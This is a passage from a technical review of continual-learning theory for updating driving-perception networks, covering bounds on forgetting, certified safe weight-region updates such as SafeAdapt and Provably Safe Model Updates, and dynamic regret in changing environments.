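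A model with three weights can keep forgetting however often it alternates between two cities, whereas repetition would remove the forgetting in a linear model. The model predicts a(bx₁ + cx₂), city one requires ab ≥ 1, and city two requires ac ≥ 1. Setting all three weights to 1 satisfies both requirements. But if the model has learned city one with a = 0.1, b = 10 and c = −10, its output in city two is ac = −1, which is too low. The nearest setting that corrects this changes a to about −0.1 and barely moves b and c, so the output in city one becomes about −1. Returning to city one flips the sign of a again, and the cycle repeats.

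If c had started at +10, the model would have been right in both cities from the beginning. Schliserman and colleagues prove more generally that, under regularity conditions on the network, a learner that starts close enough to a common solution approaches it at a geometric rate, whether the tasks come in cyclic or random order. In practice, engineers don't know where the common solution is, so they can't easily tell whether their network is close to it.

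Two other approaches do not use the geometry of solutions. PAC-Bayes theory compares the network before and after an update. Algorithmic stability measures how much the result would change if one training example were different.

### Comparing the network before and after

PAC-Bayes theory treats a trained network as a probability distribution over weights, for example by adding random noise to each weight. Write $Q_{old}$ and $Q_{new}$ for the distributions before and after an update, $L_A(w)$ for the average loss in city A with weights w, and $L_A(Q)$ for its average over weights drawn from Q. A standard inequality then gives, for any positive number λ,

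$$L_A(Q_{new}) - L_A(Q_{old}) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_{new}\,\|\,Q_{old})}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q_{old}}\, e^{\lambda\,(L_A(w) - L_A(Q_{old}))}.$$

The left side is forgetting. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the update moved the distribution, and computing it takes no data. The last term measures how much the loss in city A varies when noise disturbs the old weights. Engineers can estimate it while they still have the data from city A and then keep only the result. If losses lie between 0 and 1, this term is at most λ/8, and the best choice of λ limits forgetting to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. That limit holds for any update and training method, provided that city A has not changed, but it applies to the noisy network, not to one with fixed weights.

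This limit can be too large to be useful for networks with many weights. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, it equals the distance the weights moved divided by 2σ. For ten million weights, σ = 0.01, and an update that changes each weight by 0.0001, the limit is about 16, although the loss can't exceed 1. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. To guarantee forgetting below 0.05, the update could move each weight by only about 0.0000003. Adding more noise to the weights that matter little in city A would help, because those weights could then move further without raising the limit. This resembles elastic weight consolidation, but it also gives an upper limit on forgetting.

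Friedman and Meir (2026), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, developed bounds on forgetting for methods that keep no old examples. The bounds apply to any model and algorithm, and Friedman and Meir report that they were tight and practical on several continual-learning problems. Peng, Tadipatri and colleagues (2026), in *Recovery Guarantees for Continual Learning of Dependent Tasks*, object that the 2024 version of these bounds grows in proportion to a distance between the old and new data distributions. For two bell curves centred on zero, with variances 1 and s², that distance is proportional to |s² − 1|. If the new task is the old one with every input multiplied by ten, |s² − 1| is 99, although the two tasks differ only in their units.

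In a follow-up, *PAC-Bayes bounds for cumulative loss in Continual Learning*, Friedman and Meir bound the loss on each task just after the model has learned it. For T tasks with m examples each,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L_i(Q_i) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[\hat L_i(Q_i) + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q_i\,\|\,Q_{i-1})}{\lambda}\right] + C(\lambda, m, T).$$

Here $L_i(Q_i)$ is the expected loss on new data from task i, $\hat L_i(Q_i)$ is the loss on its training examples, and C is a correction that depends on λ and on the numbers of examples and tasks. A learner can compute every term on the right without old data. The bound was non-vacuous on several vision problems, which is encouraging, but it limits failures to learn new tasks and does not directly limit failures on old ones.

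In a related result, as the numbers of examples and tasks grow very large, the average loss is no worse than if the learner had faced each new task with either the best single model for all earlier tasks or the best model for the most recent one, whichever is better. When conditions change slowly, the model for the most recent task may already be nearly right for the next, so the order of the tasks matters here too.

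### Replacing one training example

Suppose we train a detector twice, with the same random choices, on datasets that differ in one frame from city A. If such a swap never changes the expected final loss on any image by more than ε, then the average gap between the loss on the training frames from city A and the loss on new frames from that city is also at most ε. Both kinds of frame come from the same distribution, so their average losses can differ only because the detector was trained on one kind.

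*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) uses this idea to split expected forgetting into three parts. The first is the change in loss on the old training examples. The other two are gaps between training loss and loss on new data, the first measured just after the model learns the old task and the second at the end of the whole sequence.

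For convex losses, the gaps are easy to follow. Each step of training uses one of n examples, so it picks the swapped frame with probability 1/n. That step pushes the two runs apart by at most 2ηL, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights. All other steps use identical examples and, if η is small enough, never push the runs further apart. After N steps, each gap is therefore at most

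$$\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\eta_t.$$

Later tasks add nothing to it, because both runs see the same later data.

Because a neural network's loss is not convex, each training step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β limits how fast the gradient changes. Training on later cities can therefore amplify an early difference, by an amount that depends on the learning-rate schedule. If the rate is c/t at step t and the step count restarts with each task of N steps, the amplification from task i to task T is at most $(eN)^{c\beta(T-i)}$. If the rate keeps shrinking across tasks, the limit is $(T/i)^{c\beta}$. With cβ = 1 and 1,000 steps per task, a difference from the fifth of ten tasks can grow by a factor of at most about 10¹⁷ with restarts and about 2 without them.

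Experiments suggest that the normal practice of restarting the learning rate is still worthwhile, despite this result. Zheng and colleagues divided a dataset of 100 image classes into ten tasks and trained AlexNet, an older image network, on them in sequence. The continuously shrinking rate kept forgetting close to zero but gave the lowest accuracy of the schedules they tried. With 3,550 steps per task, the rate at the start of the tenth task is about 32,000 times smaller than at the start of the first, so the network can hardly learn anything. Tests with ResNet-18 on another image dataset showed similar trends.

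The change in loss on the old training examples depends on how well old and new tasks agree:

$$\text{change on old examples} \;\le\; -G + \frac{\beta c^2L^2}{2}\,S.$$

G is the sum, over all later steps, of the learning rate times the inner product of the old and new tasks' gradients. It is positive when training on the new task also tends to reduce the old loss. S is N(T − i) for a constant learning rate, just under 2(T − i) for a rate that restarts, and less than 1/(iN) for one that keeps shrinking. The method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which removes conflicts between old and new gradients, had the highest accuracy under the first two schedules and made little difference under the third. Computing G exactly requires the old training data, so a learner that has discarded that data can't evaluate this bound.

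Another obstacle is that the bound depends heavily on its constants. For task 5 of 10, with 4,500 examples, c = 0.1 and L = 10, the bound on the final gap under the continuously shrinking rate is 0.002 if β is 10 and 3.8 if β is 100. Nobody knows the right β for a large detector over all its possible weights. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that assuming fixed limits L and β may be restrictive in practice.

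### A network with an explicit formula

Taheri, Ghosh and Mazumdar (2026) avoid unknown constants of this sort in *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* by specifying both the network and the data. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the d inputs and outputs half the square of that sum. The network adds these outputs with fixed signs, so training changes only the first-layer weights.

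Each task consists of four clouds of points around a centre. Two opposite clouds belong to one class, and the two at right angles to them belong to the other, so no straight line separates the classes. Different tasks use perpendicular directions and never contradict each other. With η as the learning rate, N steps and n examples per task, and T tasks in all, the loss on the training data of task i rises by at most

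$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{d\sqrt n} + \frac{\eta N\sqrt{T-i}}{d^2\,\mathrm{polylog}(d)} + \frac{\eta^2N^2T^2}{\sqrt m}\right)$$

with high probability. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms, and polylog(d) is a power of the logarithm of d.

The first term implies, surprisingly, that more data in later tasks reduces forgetting of earlier ones. Noise in the new examples pushes the weights in random directions, but the pushes from the two classes cancel on average, and they cancel more completely with more examples. The middle term comes from noise in the old examples that happens to overlap with the new tasks' directions. Neither more data nor a wider network reduces it, and the theory assumes that the noise is small. The last term shrinks as the network gets wider. In a very wide network each weight hardly moves during training, so the network behaves almost like a linear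 model with fixed random features. The result therefore mostly extends the linear theory.

The proof that forgetting vanishes requires about d²T examples per task, d² training steps and d⁸T⁴ neurons. For a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, d is 784, so d⁸ alone is about 10²³. Even at those sizes, the bound on forgetting falls very slowly as d grows, as one over a power of log d.

The loss on new data from an old task needs a further term, of order

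$$\frac{\eta N}{n}\,e^{\eta N(T-i+1)/\sqrt m}.$$

Suppose ηN = 100, n = 10,000 and T − i + 1 = 10. The term is then about 220 with 10,000 neurons and 0.011 with 100 million, apart from a constant. This limit applies to the average over possible training sets for the old task.

The trends appear in much smaller networks than the proof requires. Taheri and colleagues tested networks with 100 to 10,000 neurons, and increasing the number from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no difference. With six tasks, training longer, for 4,000 steps per task instead of 2,000, left the network with a higher loss on the first task. When a network learned from 50 examples to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart and then moved on to 2 and 3, more examples of the new digits generally meant less forgetting of the old ones. The researchers saw some of the same effects in small transformers.

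They also examined a penalty that pulls all weights equally towards their previous values. For very wide networks, this penalty has the same effect as a smaller learning rate. If the learning rate times the penalty strength is 0.01, a thousand steps with the penalty are equivalent to a thousand ordinary steps one tenth the size. The proof doesn't cover elastic weight consolidation, which protects some weights more than others.

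More data doesn't always help. In *Formalizing Forgetting*, Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026) studied learners that see each example only once. In their experiments, less data per task went with higher accuracy and less forgetting. I think the two findings are compatible once training steps are counted.

In a single pass over the data, each extra example adds a training step and moves the weights further, whereas Taheri and colleagues could add examples without adding steps.

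Cao and colleagues prove their bounds only for convex losses, and the bounds limit how far the weights drift from the best setting for an old task, not the loss on that task. The task order that gives the lower bound depends on the number of examples per task. If the learning rate times the minimum curvature of the loss is 0.001, the bound is lower with similar tasks spaced apart when each task has more than about 1,400 examples, and lower with them grouped together when each has fewer. This threshold depends on a factor of 4 that comes from the proof technique, so it would be unwise to use it to plan a test fleet's route.

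### What remembering costs

Memory can allow a stronger guarantee if the tasks are related in a known way. Peng and colleagues assume that one true function links inputs to answers in all tasks, up to noise, and that each later input is a fixed transformation of earlier ones. Rotated digits fit this description, and so do successive scans of one scene from a moving camera. Images of Leeds are not a fixed transformation of images of Lyon, so the assumption suits an ageing sensor better than a new city.

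Under these conditions, Peng and colleagues bound the estimation error, the gap between the learned function and the true one across tasks. For replay with suitable task weights, the bound is inversely proportional to the total number of available examples. Equal weights achieve the same rate if the memory keeps a constant fraction of every task's data, but storage then grows with the number of tasks, as it does in the general lower bound on memory. The bound also depends much less on scale, since multiplying the inputs by s adds only a logarithmic factor in s. They also prove bounds for knowledge distillation, which stores no old examples and instead penalises differences between the new model's answers and the old model's.

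A learner can also store a summary of the old loss instead of examples. *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* (Li, Wu and Braverman, 2026) studies this approach on two linear regression tasks, using a penalty built from the curvature of the first task's loss. The learner describes this curvature with a limited number of vectors. More vectors take more memory but reduce the combined error on the two tasks, and with enough vectors the learner does about as well as one that trains on both tasks at once. For a model with ten million weights, one vector takes 40 megabytes at four bytes per number, and a hundred take 4 gigabytes, far less than the full curvature matrix needs.

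### Is there a usable number for a car?

| Work | Main assumptions | Quantity bounded | Largest model tested or covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friedman and Meir, on forgetting | No stored examples; any model or algorithm | Forgetting | Several continual-learning problems |
| Friedman and Meir, on cumulative loss | Independent examples within each task | Average loss on each new task | Several vision problems |
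| Zheng and colleagues | Known limits on the loss's slope and curvature | Expected forgetting | ResNet-18 |
| Taheri and colleagues | Very wide two-layer network, perpendicular tasks, little noise | Forgetting on training data and on new data | Small transformers, in experiments only |
| Cao and colleagues | Convex loss, one pass over the data | Expected drift from old optimum | Small networks, in experiments only |
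| Schliserman and colleagues | Homogeneous network that starts near a common solution | Distance to a solution | Deep networks, in theory |
| Peng and colleagues | One true function; later inputs are transformations of earlier ones | Estimation error across tasks | Nonlinear regression, in theory |
| Li, Wu and Braverman | Two linear regression tasks | Error on both tasks together | Linear models, in theory |

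None of these results gives a usable number for a whole perception network. The best prospect is for a car maker to freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer, because the loss is then convex in the weights that change. Suppose the last layer decides whether a pedestrian is present, and its input features are scaled to length at most 1, so that L is 1. With 100,000 frames, 10,000 single-frame steps and a constant learning rate of 0.01, the stability bound limits each gap to 0.002. Engineers who kept the old training frames could measure the change in loss on them and add 0.004 to get a meaningful limit on forgetting. However, this limit applies to the average over possible datasets, and a frozen network may not adapt well to snow.

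A simpler option for engineers who keep old frames is to set some aside for testing and never train on them. With 10,000 independent test frames from city A, there is at most a 1% chance that a finished update's true error rate exceeds the measured rate by more than 1.5 percentage points. This holds for any network and any training method, and engineers can run the test before installing the update. When errors are rare, an exact calculation gives a tighter bound. For example, 10 misses in 10,000 frames put the true miss rate below about 0.2%, with 99% confidence. Testing a hundred updates on the same frames widens the 1.5-point margin to 2.1 points, provided that the engineers don't use the results to design later updates.

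The requirement that examples be independent is hard to meet because consecutive video frames are nearly identical. 10,000 frames from twenty drives may carry little more information than twenty independent examples, so a test fleet has to collect its old-city frames on many separate days and streets.

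## Can an update be proved harmless before it is installed?

An update can be proved harmless before it is installed, within limits. While engineers still have the data from an old task, they can compute a region of weight settings that all meet a stated requirement on that task. The model will keep meeting the requirement as long as later updates keep its weights inside that region, whatever the new data or training method. The proof is a certificate, which means that a computation has checked a stated property for every case in a stated set. So far, useful certificates exist only for small networks and for the last layers of larger ones.

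### Boxes of weights

The approach began with *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022). Its example is a car that learns to drive in snow during the winter and must not lose that skill when it trains on summer roads. The weight settings that work in snow form an irregular region, and Knoblauch and colleagues showed that finding a setting common to several such regions is NP-hard. Wołczyk and colleagues avoid this problem by looking only for boxes. A box assigns each weight an interval and contains every setting whose weights all lie within their intervals. If two boxes overlap, their overlap is also a box, which a computer can find by comparing endpoints. However, a box leaves out many settings that would also have worked.

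The InterContiNet algorithm learns each task in two phases. It first trains the centres of the intervals in the ordinary way, keeping them inside the previous task's box. Then it gives every interval the largest width that fits in that box and narrows the intervals until even the worst setting within them meets an accuracy threshold. Engineers set this threshold as a share of the accuracy just reached. On a sequence of clothing images, the network finished the first task at 95.3% accuracy. A share of 95% therefore guarantees that accuracy on that task's training images stays at or above about 90.5% (0.95 × 95.3%) during all later training.

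InterContiNet beat elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on handwritten digits learned in five pairs. When it was given the pair each digit belonged to, its final average accuracy was 98.9%, against 97.0% for EWC. When it had to choose among all ten digits, its accuracy was 40.7%, against 18.9% for EWC and 98.5% for a network trained on everything at once. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the guarantee was of little use. The chosen share was 0.1, so the guaranteed accuracy was at most 10% on tasks with two classes each, where random guessing is right half the time.

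### What counts as a safe update

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, separated the search for the region from the method of training. Let θ be the weights of the deployed checkpoint, D′ a new dataset, and M(θ, D′) the change that an update procedure makes to the weights. Let φ measure error, for example as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The procedure is δ-safe if

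$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{old}}\big[\varphi(\theta + M(\theta, D'),\,x,\,y)\big] \le \delta \quad \text{for every } D'.$$

With δ = 0.05, the expected error rate on the old task stays at or below 5% after training on any dataset D′, even one poisoned by an attacker. The deployed checkpoint must already meet this requirement, because D′ may be empty. A procedure that never changes the weights is also δ-safe, so the definition alone does not lead to a useful method.

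A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight settings that contains the deployed checkpoint and in which every setting meets the requirement. Any training method becomes δ-safe if a program moves the weights back to the nearest point in the region after each step. If the region is a box, this means clipping each weight to its interval. Enlarging the region leaves more settings to choose from when learning the new task, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest region they can certify.

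### Checking every setting in one pass

A box gives each weight a range, so it contains infinitely many settings, but interval bound propagation bounds the output for all of them in a single calculation. Suppose a neuron has inputs 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, and the detector reports a pedestrian whenever the neuron's output is at least 0.4. The output is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8, so the detector reports a pedestrian. If each weight can vary by 0.1 in either direction, the lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 + 1 × (−0.3) = 0.5, so the detector still reports a pedestrian at every setting in the box.

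| Step | Lowest value | Highest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First input times first weight: 2 × [0.4, 0.6] | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Second input times second weight: 1 × [−0.3, −0.1] | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| After ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The output never falls below 0.5, so every setting in the box detects this pedestrian. In a deeper network, the interval from one layer becomes an input to the next, where the weights are intervals too. The program multiplies each endpoint of the input by each endpoint of the weight and keeps the smallest and largest products. If the next weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the product lies between 0.45 and 1.21.

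At the last layer, the program compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer still scores highest, all settings in the box get that frame right. Certified accuracy is the share of frames that pass this check. Any network from inside the box is at least this accurate on the same frames, and may well be more accurate. The whole calculation takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary pass through the network.

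### Searching for the largest box

In the two-weight example, the largest box allows the two weights to vary by different amounts. If they may vary by up to r₁ and r₂ in either direction, the lowest output is 0.8 − 2r₁ − r₂, so the requirement is 2r₁ + r₂ ≤ 0.4. Equal values of 0.133 give a box with an area of 0.071. The largest box has r₁ = 0.1 and r₂ = 0.2, with an area of 0.08. The first weight gets the narrower interval because its input is twice as large.

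No such formula exists for a whole network, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a primal-dual search. For a box T, it works with the quantity

$$L(T,\lambda) = \text{size}(T) + \lambda\,\big(\delta - \text{bound on the error in } T\big).$$

The search alternates between adjusting the box to increase L and adjusting the nonnegative multiplier λ to decrease L. When the error bound exceeds δ, λ rises until shrinking the box increases L. When the bound is below δ, λ falls and the box grows. In the two-weight example, with the logarithm of the area as the size and 0.4 − 2r₁ − r₂ as the slack, the search should settle at λ = 5 and the box just described.

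The search needs smooth functions, but accuracy jumps when an answer flips between right and wrong. The search therefore uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, and a final pass certifies the finished box by its true accuracy. The guarantee depends only on that final pass, so it holds even if a poor search yields a small box.

The largest box is not always the most useful. In one run on digits, the boxes that left the most room for the second task appeared early. Later steps seemed mainly to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that matter most stayed almost fixed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes along the way and certify each one. During the next task, they project the proposed weights onto the closest box, or onto the box with the lowest loss on the current batch.

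After several tasks, the weights must stay in the overlap of all the tasks' boxes. If a weight's range is 0.4 to 0.6 in city A's box and 0.5 to 0.8 in city B's, later updates must keep it between 0.5 and 0.6. The overlap always contains the current weights, because the model learned city B without leaving city A's box. But the overlap can become so small that the model hardly learns anything more.

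### The price of a finite test set

The definition concerns the expected error over everything the old task could produce, while the certificate covers only a finite set of cases. Hoeffding's inequality bridges the gap. If N independent cases give a certified error rate of ê, then with probability at least 1 − β the true error rate for every setting in the box is at most

$$\hat e + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

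For 2,000 cases and 95% confidence, the correction is √(2.996/4,000) = 0.027, or about 2.7 percentage points. A certified accuracy of 97% therefore supports a promise of 94.3%. Reducing the correction to one point takes about 15,000 cases. With five old tasks at 95% confidence each, the chance that at least one promise fails could be as high as 25%. Raising the confidence to 99% for each task lowers that limit to 5% but increases the correction to 3.4 points.

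Engineers need to make this correction only once per box, however many updates follow, because a certified frame is right under every setting in the box. The argument holds only if the test cases were not used to choose the box. The pseudocode in *Provably Safe Model Updates* uses the same dataset to train the model and to search for its region, so a strict guarantee would need a fresh dataset for the final check. If engineers save ten boxes and want certificates that hold for all of them, the correction grows from 2.7 to 3.6 points.

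InterContiNet has no such correction. Its guarantees are computed on the training images, and the paper acknowledges that the model might respond differently to new ones.

### Certified and measured accuracy

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST, which divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. After each task, they compared the measured accuracy on all tasks so far with the certified minimum. They averaged the results without stored data over 100 runs.

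- **The network knows which pair it faces.** All the continual-learning methods learned the new pairs and kept the old ones, so the certificate came at little cost in measured accuracy.
- **It always answers "odd" or "even".** Average accuracy declined for every method as tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive on average and kept more of the first task than its rivals did.
- **It chooses among all the digits seen so far.** Accuracy also declined here. The certified method stayed competitive and was able to state a minimum, which EWC cannot do.

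InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse in these tests, leaving the network little room to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues attribute this to numerical instability. They see a symptom of it in the step sizes InterContiNet's inventors used to adjust the intervals, since those step sizes ranged from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. Training on two digit-recognition tasks took 43 seconds with the new method, 70 with InterContiNet and 16 with plain sequential training.

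The Split-CIFAR test used photographs and ResNet-18, a much deeper network. Training covered the whole network on the first task but only the final layer afterwards. In the setting where the network always answers "animal" or "not an animal", the certified method's measured accuracy was consistently higher than that of the baselines, but its certified minimum was lower than the accuracy the baselines actually achieved, which is normal for a worst-case figure. A safety case that relies on the certificate therefore has to use a number much lower than the measured accuracy. Choosing among all the classes remained very hard for every method.

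This is encouraging evidence for certified updates to a classifier's last layer. The layers of ResNet-18 that turn pixels into features never changed after the first task, so the result doesn't show whether updates to the whole network can be certified.

### From labels to actions

A robot's policy chooses actions, which affect the situations the robot meets next. A certificate based on situations the old policy visited might therefore miss those that an updated policy visits. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) solves this for small worlds by listing every situation that matters.

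Engineers first give each pair of state and action an unsafety label, which is 1 if the action has any chance of leading to an unsafe state in the next step and 0 otherwise. A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. In Frozen Lake, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, every square next to a hole is safety-critical. Engineers can write the labels as a rule, such as "if a hole is to the left, moving left is unsafe", without a full model of how the world behaves.

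The policy's top-rated action must be safe in every safety-critical state. To search for a box, the method replaces this yes-or-no condition with the total probability that the policy gives to safe actions. If M of the actions are safe, a total above M/(1 + M) guarantees that the top-rated action is safe. With two safe actions, for example, a total above 2/3 means that one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3. A policy can also be safe with a lower total, so the condition rejects some safe policies.

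The search then finds a box in which every policy passes the test. Anisimov and colleagues call it a Rashomon set. The robot learns its new task with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the program clips the weights to the box after every step. Because the list of critical states is complete, the guarantee holds with certainty and needs no correction for sample size. It assumes a finite number of states and actions, a starting policy that passes the test, at least one safe action in every critical state, and a robot that always takes its top-rated action. Unlike a safety filter, the method does not override actions while the robot operates.

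In the experiments, the holes moved between the old task and the new one. These are averages over repeated runs on two of the maps:

| Map and method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: episodes without an unsafe action | New task: success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard 4 × 4, plain PPO | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Standard 4 × 4, EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| Standard 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |
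| Diagonal 8 × 8, plain PPO | 49% | 0% | 100% |
| Diagonal 8 × 8, EWC | 79% | 12% | 100% |
| Diagonal 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The EWC results show that an average over states can be high even when many episodes are unsafe. On the small map, EWC kept the right choice in 94% of critical states, but 40% of its episodes included an unsafe action, because one bad choice on the usual route is enough. SafeAdapt avoided this problem, though doing so led to some failures to reach the goal on the larger map.

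A second game, Poisoned Apple, shows that a policy can stay safe but perform worse. The agent has to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After learning a new layout, the SafeAdapt agent never made an unsafe choice in the old one, but its reward there had dropped from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain PPO. With EWC, the reward was slightly higher, at 1.02. Agents trained with all three methods avoided the poisoned apples on the routes they took, so the certificate helped only in states they did not visit.

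Extending this to a car is difficult because the labels cover only the next step. A car at 100 km/h needs roughly 55 metres to brake to a stop, so with a wall 30 metres ahead, the car may have no safe action left. The guarantee assumes that this never happens. Engineers would also have to label as unsafe the earlier states from which a crash is unavoidable, which requires a model of how the car moves. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving such labels from a precomputed safety filter.

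The follow-up, CertAlign, extends the tests from Frozen Lake to Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. In Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, CertAlign was the only method that kept the old task's behaviour both provably and in practice and could still learn something new. Lunar Lander is the more relevant test for robots because position and speed vary continuously. No one can list every state, as they can for a grid, so what a certificate guarantees depends heavily on which states it covers.

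### How far the promise reaches

Certified updating is useful because it places no conditions on the new data or the training algorithm. This matters most for a machine that learns on board, because nobody can test every intermediate weight setting. It also helps if privacy rules force a company to delete the old data, or if a regulator approves changes in advance. A company that retrains offline and keeps its old test frames gains less, because it can retest the finished update. Retesting gives a tighter figure because it measures the updated network itself, while the certified figure is for the worst network in the box of allowed weights.

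Some methods offer weaker guarantees under similar names. *HINT* (Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to generate the weight intervals. Its guarantee holds if the intervals for all tasks overlap and a penalty preserves the second network's output for earlier tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues object that this is not strictly sound, because no hard limit constrains the second network's weights. *Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) describes a "global forgetting-free guarantee" from correcting an update after training. It holds only for replayed examples and only to first order, that is, for very small changes. If the loss has a curvature of 10 along the update, moving the weights by 0.5 can still raise the loss by about ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25.

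A real certificate covers only the old task as it was when engineers collected the test cases. If the camera in city A ages, the error rate there can exceed δ without any update. If the right answer for a frame changes but every setting in the certified box gives the old one, no update inside the box can learn the new answer. After a city rebuilds a junction, engineers have to remove the outdated cases and compute a new region, which they can do only if they have kept the rest of the data.

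The certificate also does not guarantee that the model can learn the new task. In a digit-classification test where the model had to choose among all the classes, accuracy on the second task was only 20% with an ordinary certified box. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose two remedies.

One approach is to bias the search towards weights that the next task will need. Researchers used a small sample of data from that task to estimate which weights mattered for it, froze 82.5% of the weights and searched for a box in the rest. Average accuracy on the second task rose to 73%. Without such a sample, the best average was 39%, and results varied widely between runs. A company that plans to launch in a particular city can collect a sample in advance, but not for a change that nobody expects. The share of weights frozen also matters, since freezing 95% reduced accuracy to 7% or less.

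The other remedy is a replay buffer. With stored examples from the old tasks, the program can compute a new region around the current weights instead of staying in the overlap of all the earlier boxes. This considerably improved accuracy when the network had to choose among all the digits. It made little difference when the network was told which pair of digits to choose between, because the original boxes already left enough room. The published procedure draws 200 stored examples per task for each new region. At 95% confidence, the finite-sample correction takes 8.7 points off a certificate based on 200 cases, so a small buffer gives the model more room to change but weakens the guarantee.

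Depth is the hardest limit for a perception network. If each neuron has 100 inputs and weights of size 0.1 with mixed signs, signals of size 1 stay at about that size from layer to layer, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Interval arithmetic adds uncertainties regardless of sign, so an uncertainty of 0.001 in every input can grow to 100 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.01 after one layer and to 1 after three, which is as large as the signal. The search therefore has to make the intervals in the early layers extremely narrow, which in a deep network effectively freezes those layers. Batch normalisation, a common layer type that rescales signals by running averages, causes a further problem, because there is no way to bound the averages of data that have not yet arrived. One way around this is to freeze the averages after the first task.

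Tighter bounds should help with deeper networks. Suppose two neurons both pass on the output from the earlier example, which lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as independent and returns a range from −0.6 to 0.6. A method called CROWN expresses each bound as a linear function of earlier signals, so the shared part can cancel. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends CROWN to networks whose weights are intervals, which is the form that certified updating needs. Anisimov and colleagues name it as a possible replacement for interval bound propagation in SafeAdapt, though it needs more computation. Their grid-world certificates still use the looser method.

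## How closely can a learner follow a changing world?

A learner can follow a changing world closely if conditions change little, on average, from one step to the next. For convex problems, the lowest achievable average excess loss is, up to a constant factor, the cube root of the average change per step. Certificates do not guarantee that a learner keeps up, because a car whose weights stay inside a certified region may still be badly wrong about current road conditions. Guarantees are weaker for robots whose actions affect what happens next, and critics have found an error in the proof of the best-known of these guarantees.

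### The right benchmark

Regret is a learner's total loss minus the total loss of some benchmark. For static regret, the benchmark is the single action that would have done best over the whole period, chosen with hindsight. For dynamic regret, it is the best action at each moment. If $f_t(x)$ is the loss of action x at step t, and the learner chooses $x_t$, then over T steps

$$\text{static} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x), \qquad \text{dynamic} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \min_x f_t(x).$$

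*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example of how much static and dynamic regret can differ. The action is a number x between −1 and 2. Its loss is x² in the first half of the period and x² − 2x in the second, so the best action is 0 at first and 1 later. For a car, x could represent how early it brakes on a road that is dry in the first half and wet in the second. The best single action is 0.5, which brakes too early on the dry road and too late on the wet one. Its loss is 0.25 higher than that of the best available action at every step. Over 10,000 steps, a car that always chooses 0.5 has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 2,500.

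### A budget for change

No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the world may change arbitrarily. Besbes and colleagues therefore assume a variation budget V, an upper limit on the total change in the loss function:

$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \max_x \left|f_t(x) - f_{t-1}(x)\right| \le V.$$

One large jump or many small changes may use up this budget. In the braking example, the loss changes once, by at most 4, so a budget of 4 is enough.

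A simple way to adapt is to take an algorithm with low static regret and restart it every Δ steps. If S(Δ) is its static regret over Δ steps, the dynamic regret of the whole procedure is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{T}{\Delta} \right\rceil S(\Delta) + 2\Delta V.$$

Frequent restarts mean that the learner keeps relearning from little data. Rare restarts mean that it relies on outdated data. With T = 10,000, V = 10 and S(Δ) = √Δ, the bound comes out as follows:

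| Steps between restarts | Cost of relearning | Cost of outdated data | Average per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3,162 | 200 | 0.34 |
| 40 | 1,581 | 800 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 20,000 | 2.03 |

Besbes and colleagues restart every $(T/V)^{2/3}$ steps, here 100, and obtain a dynamic regret of order

$$V^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

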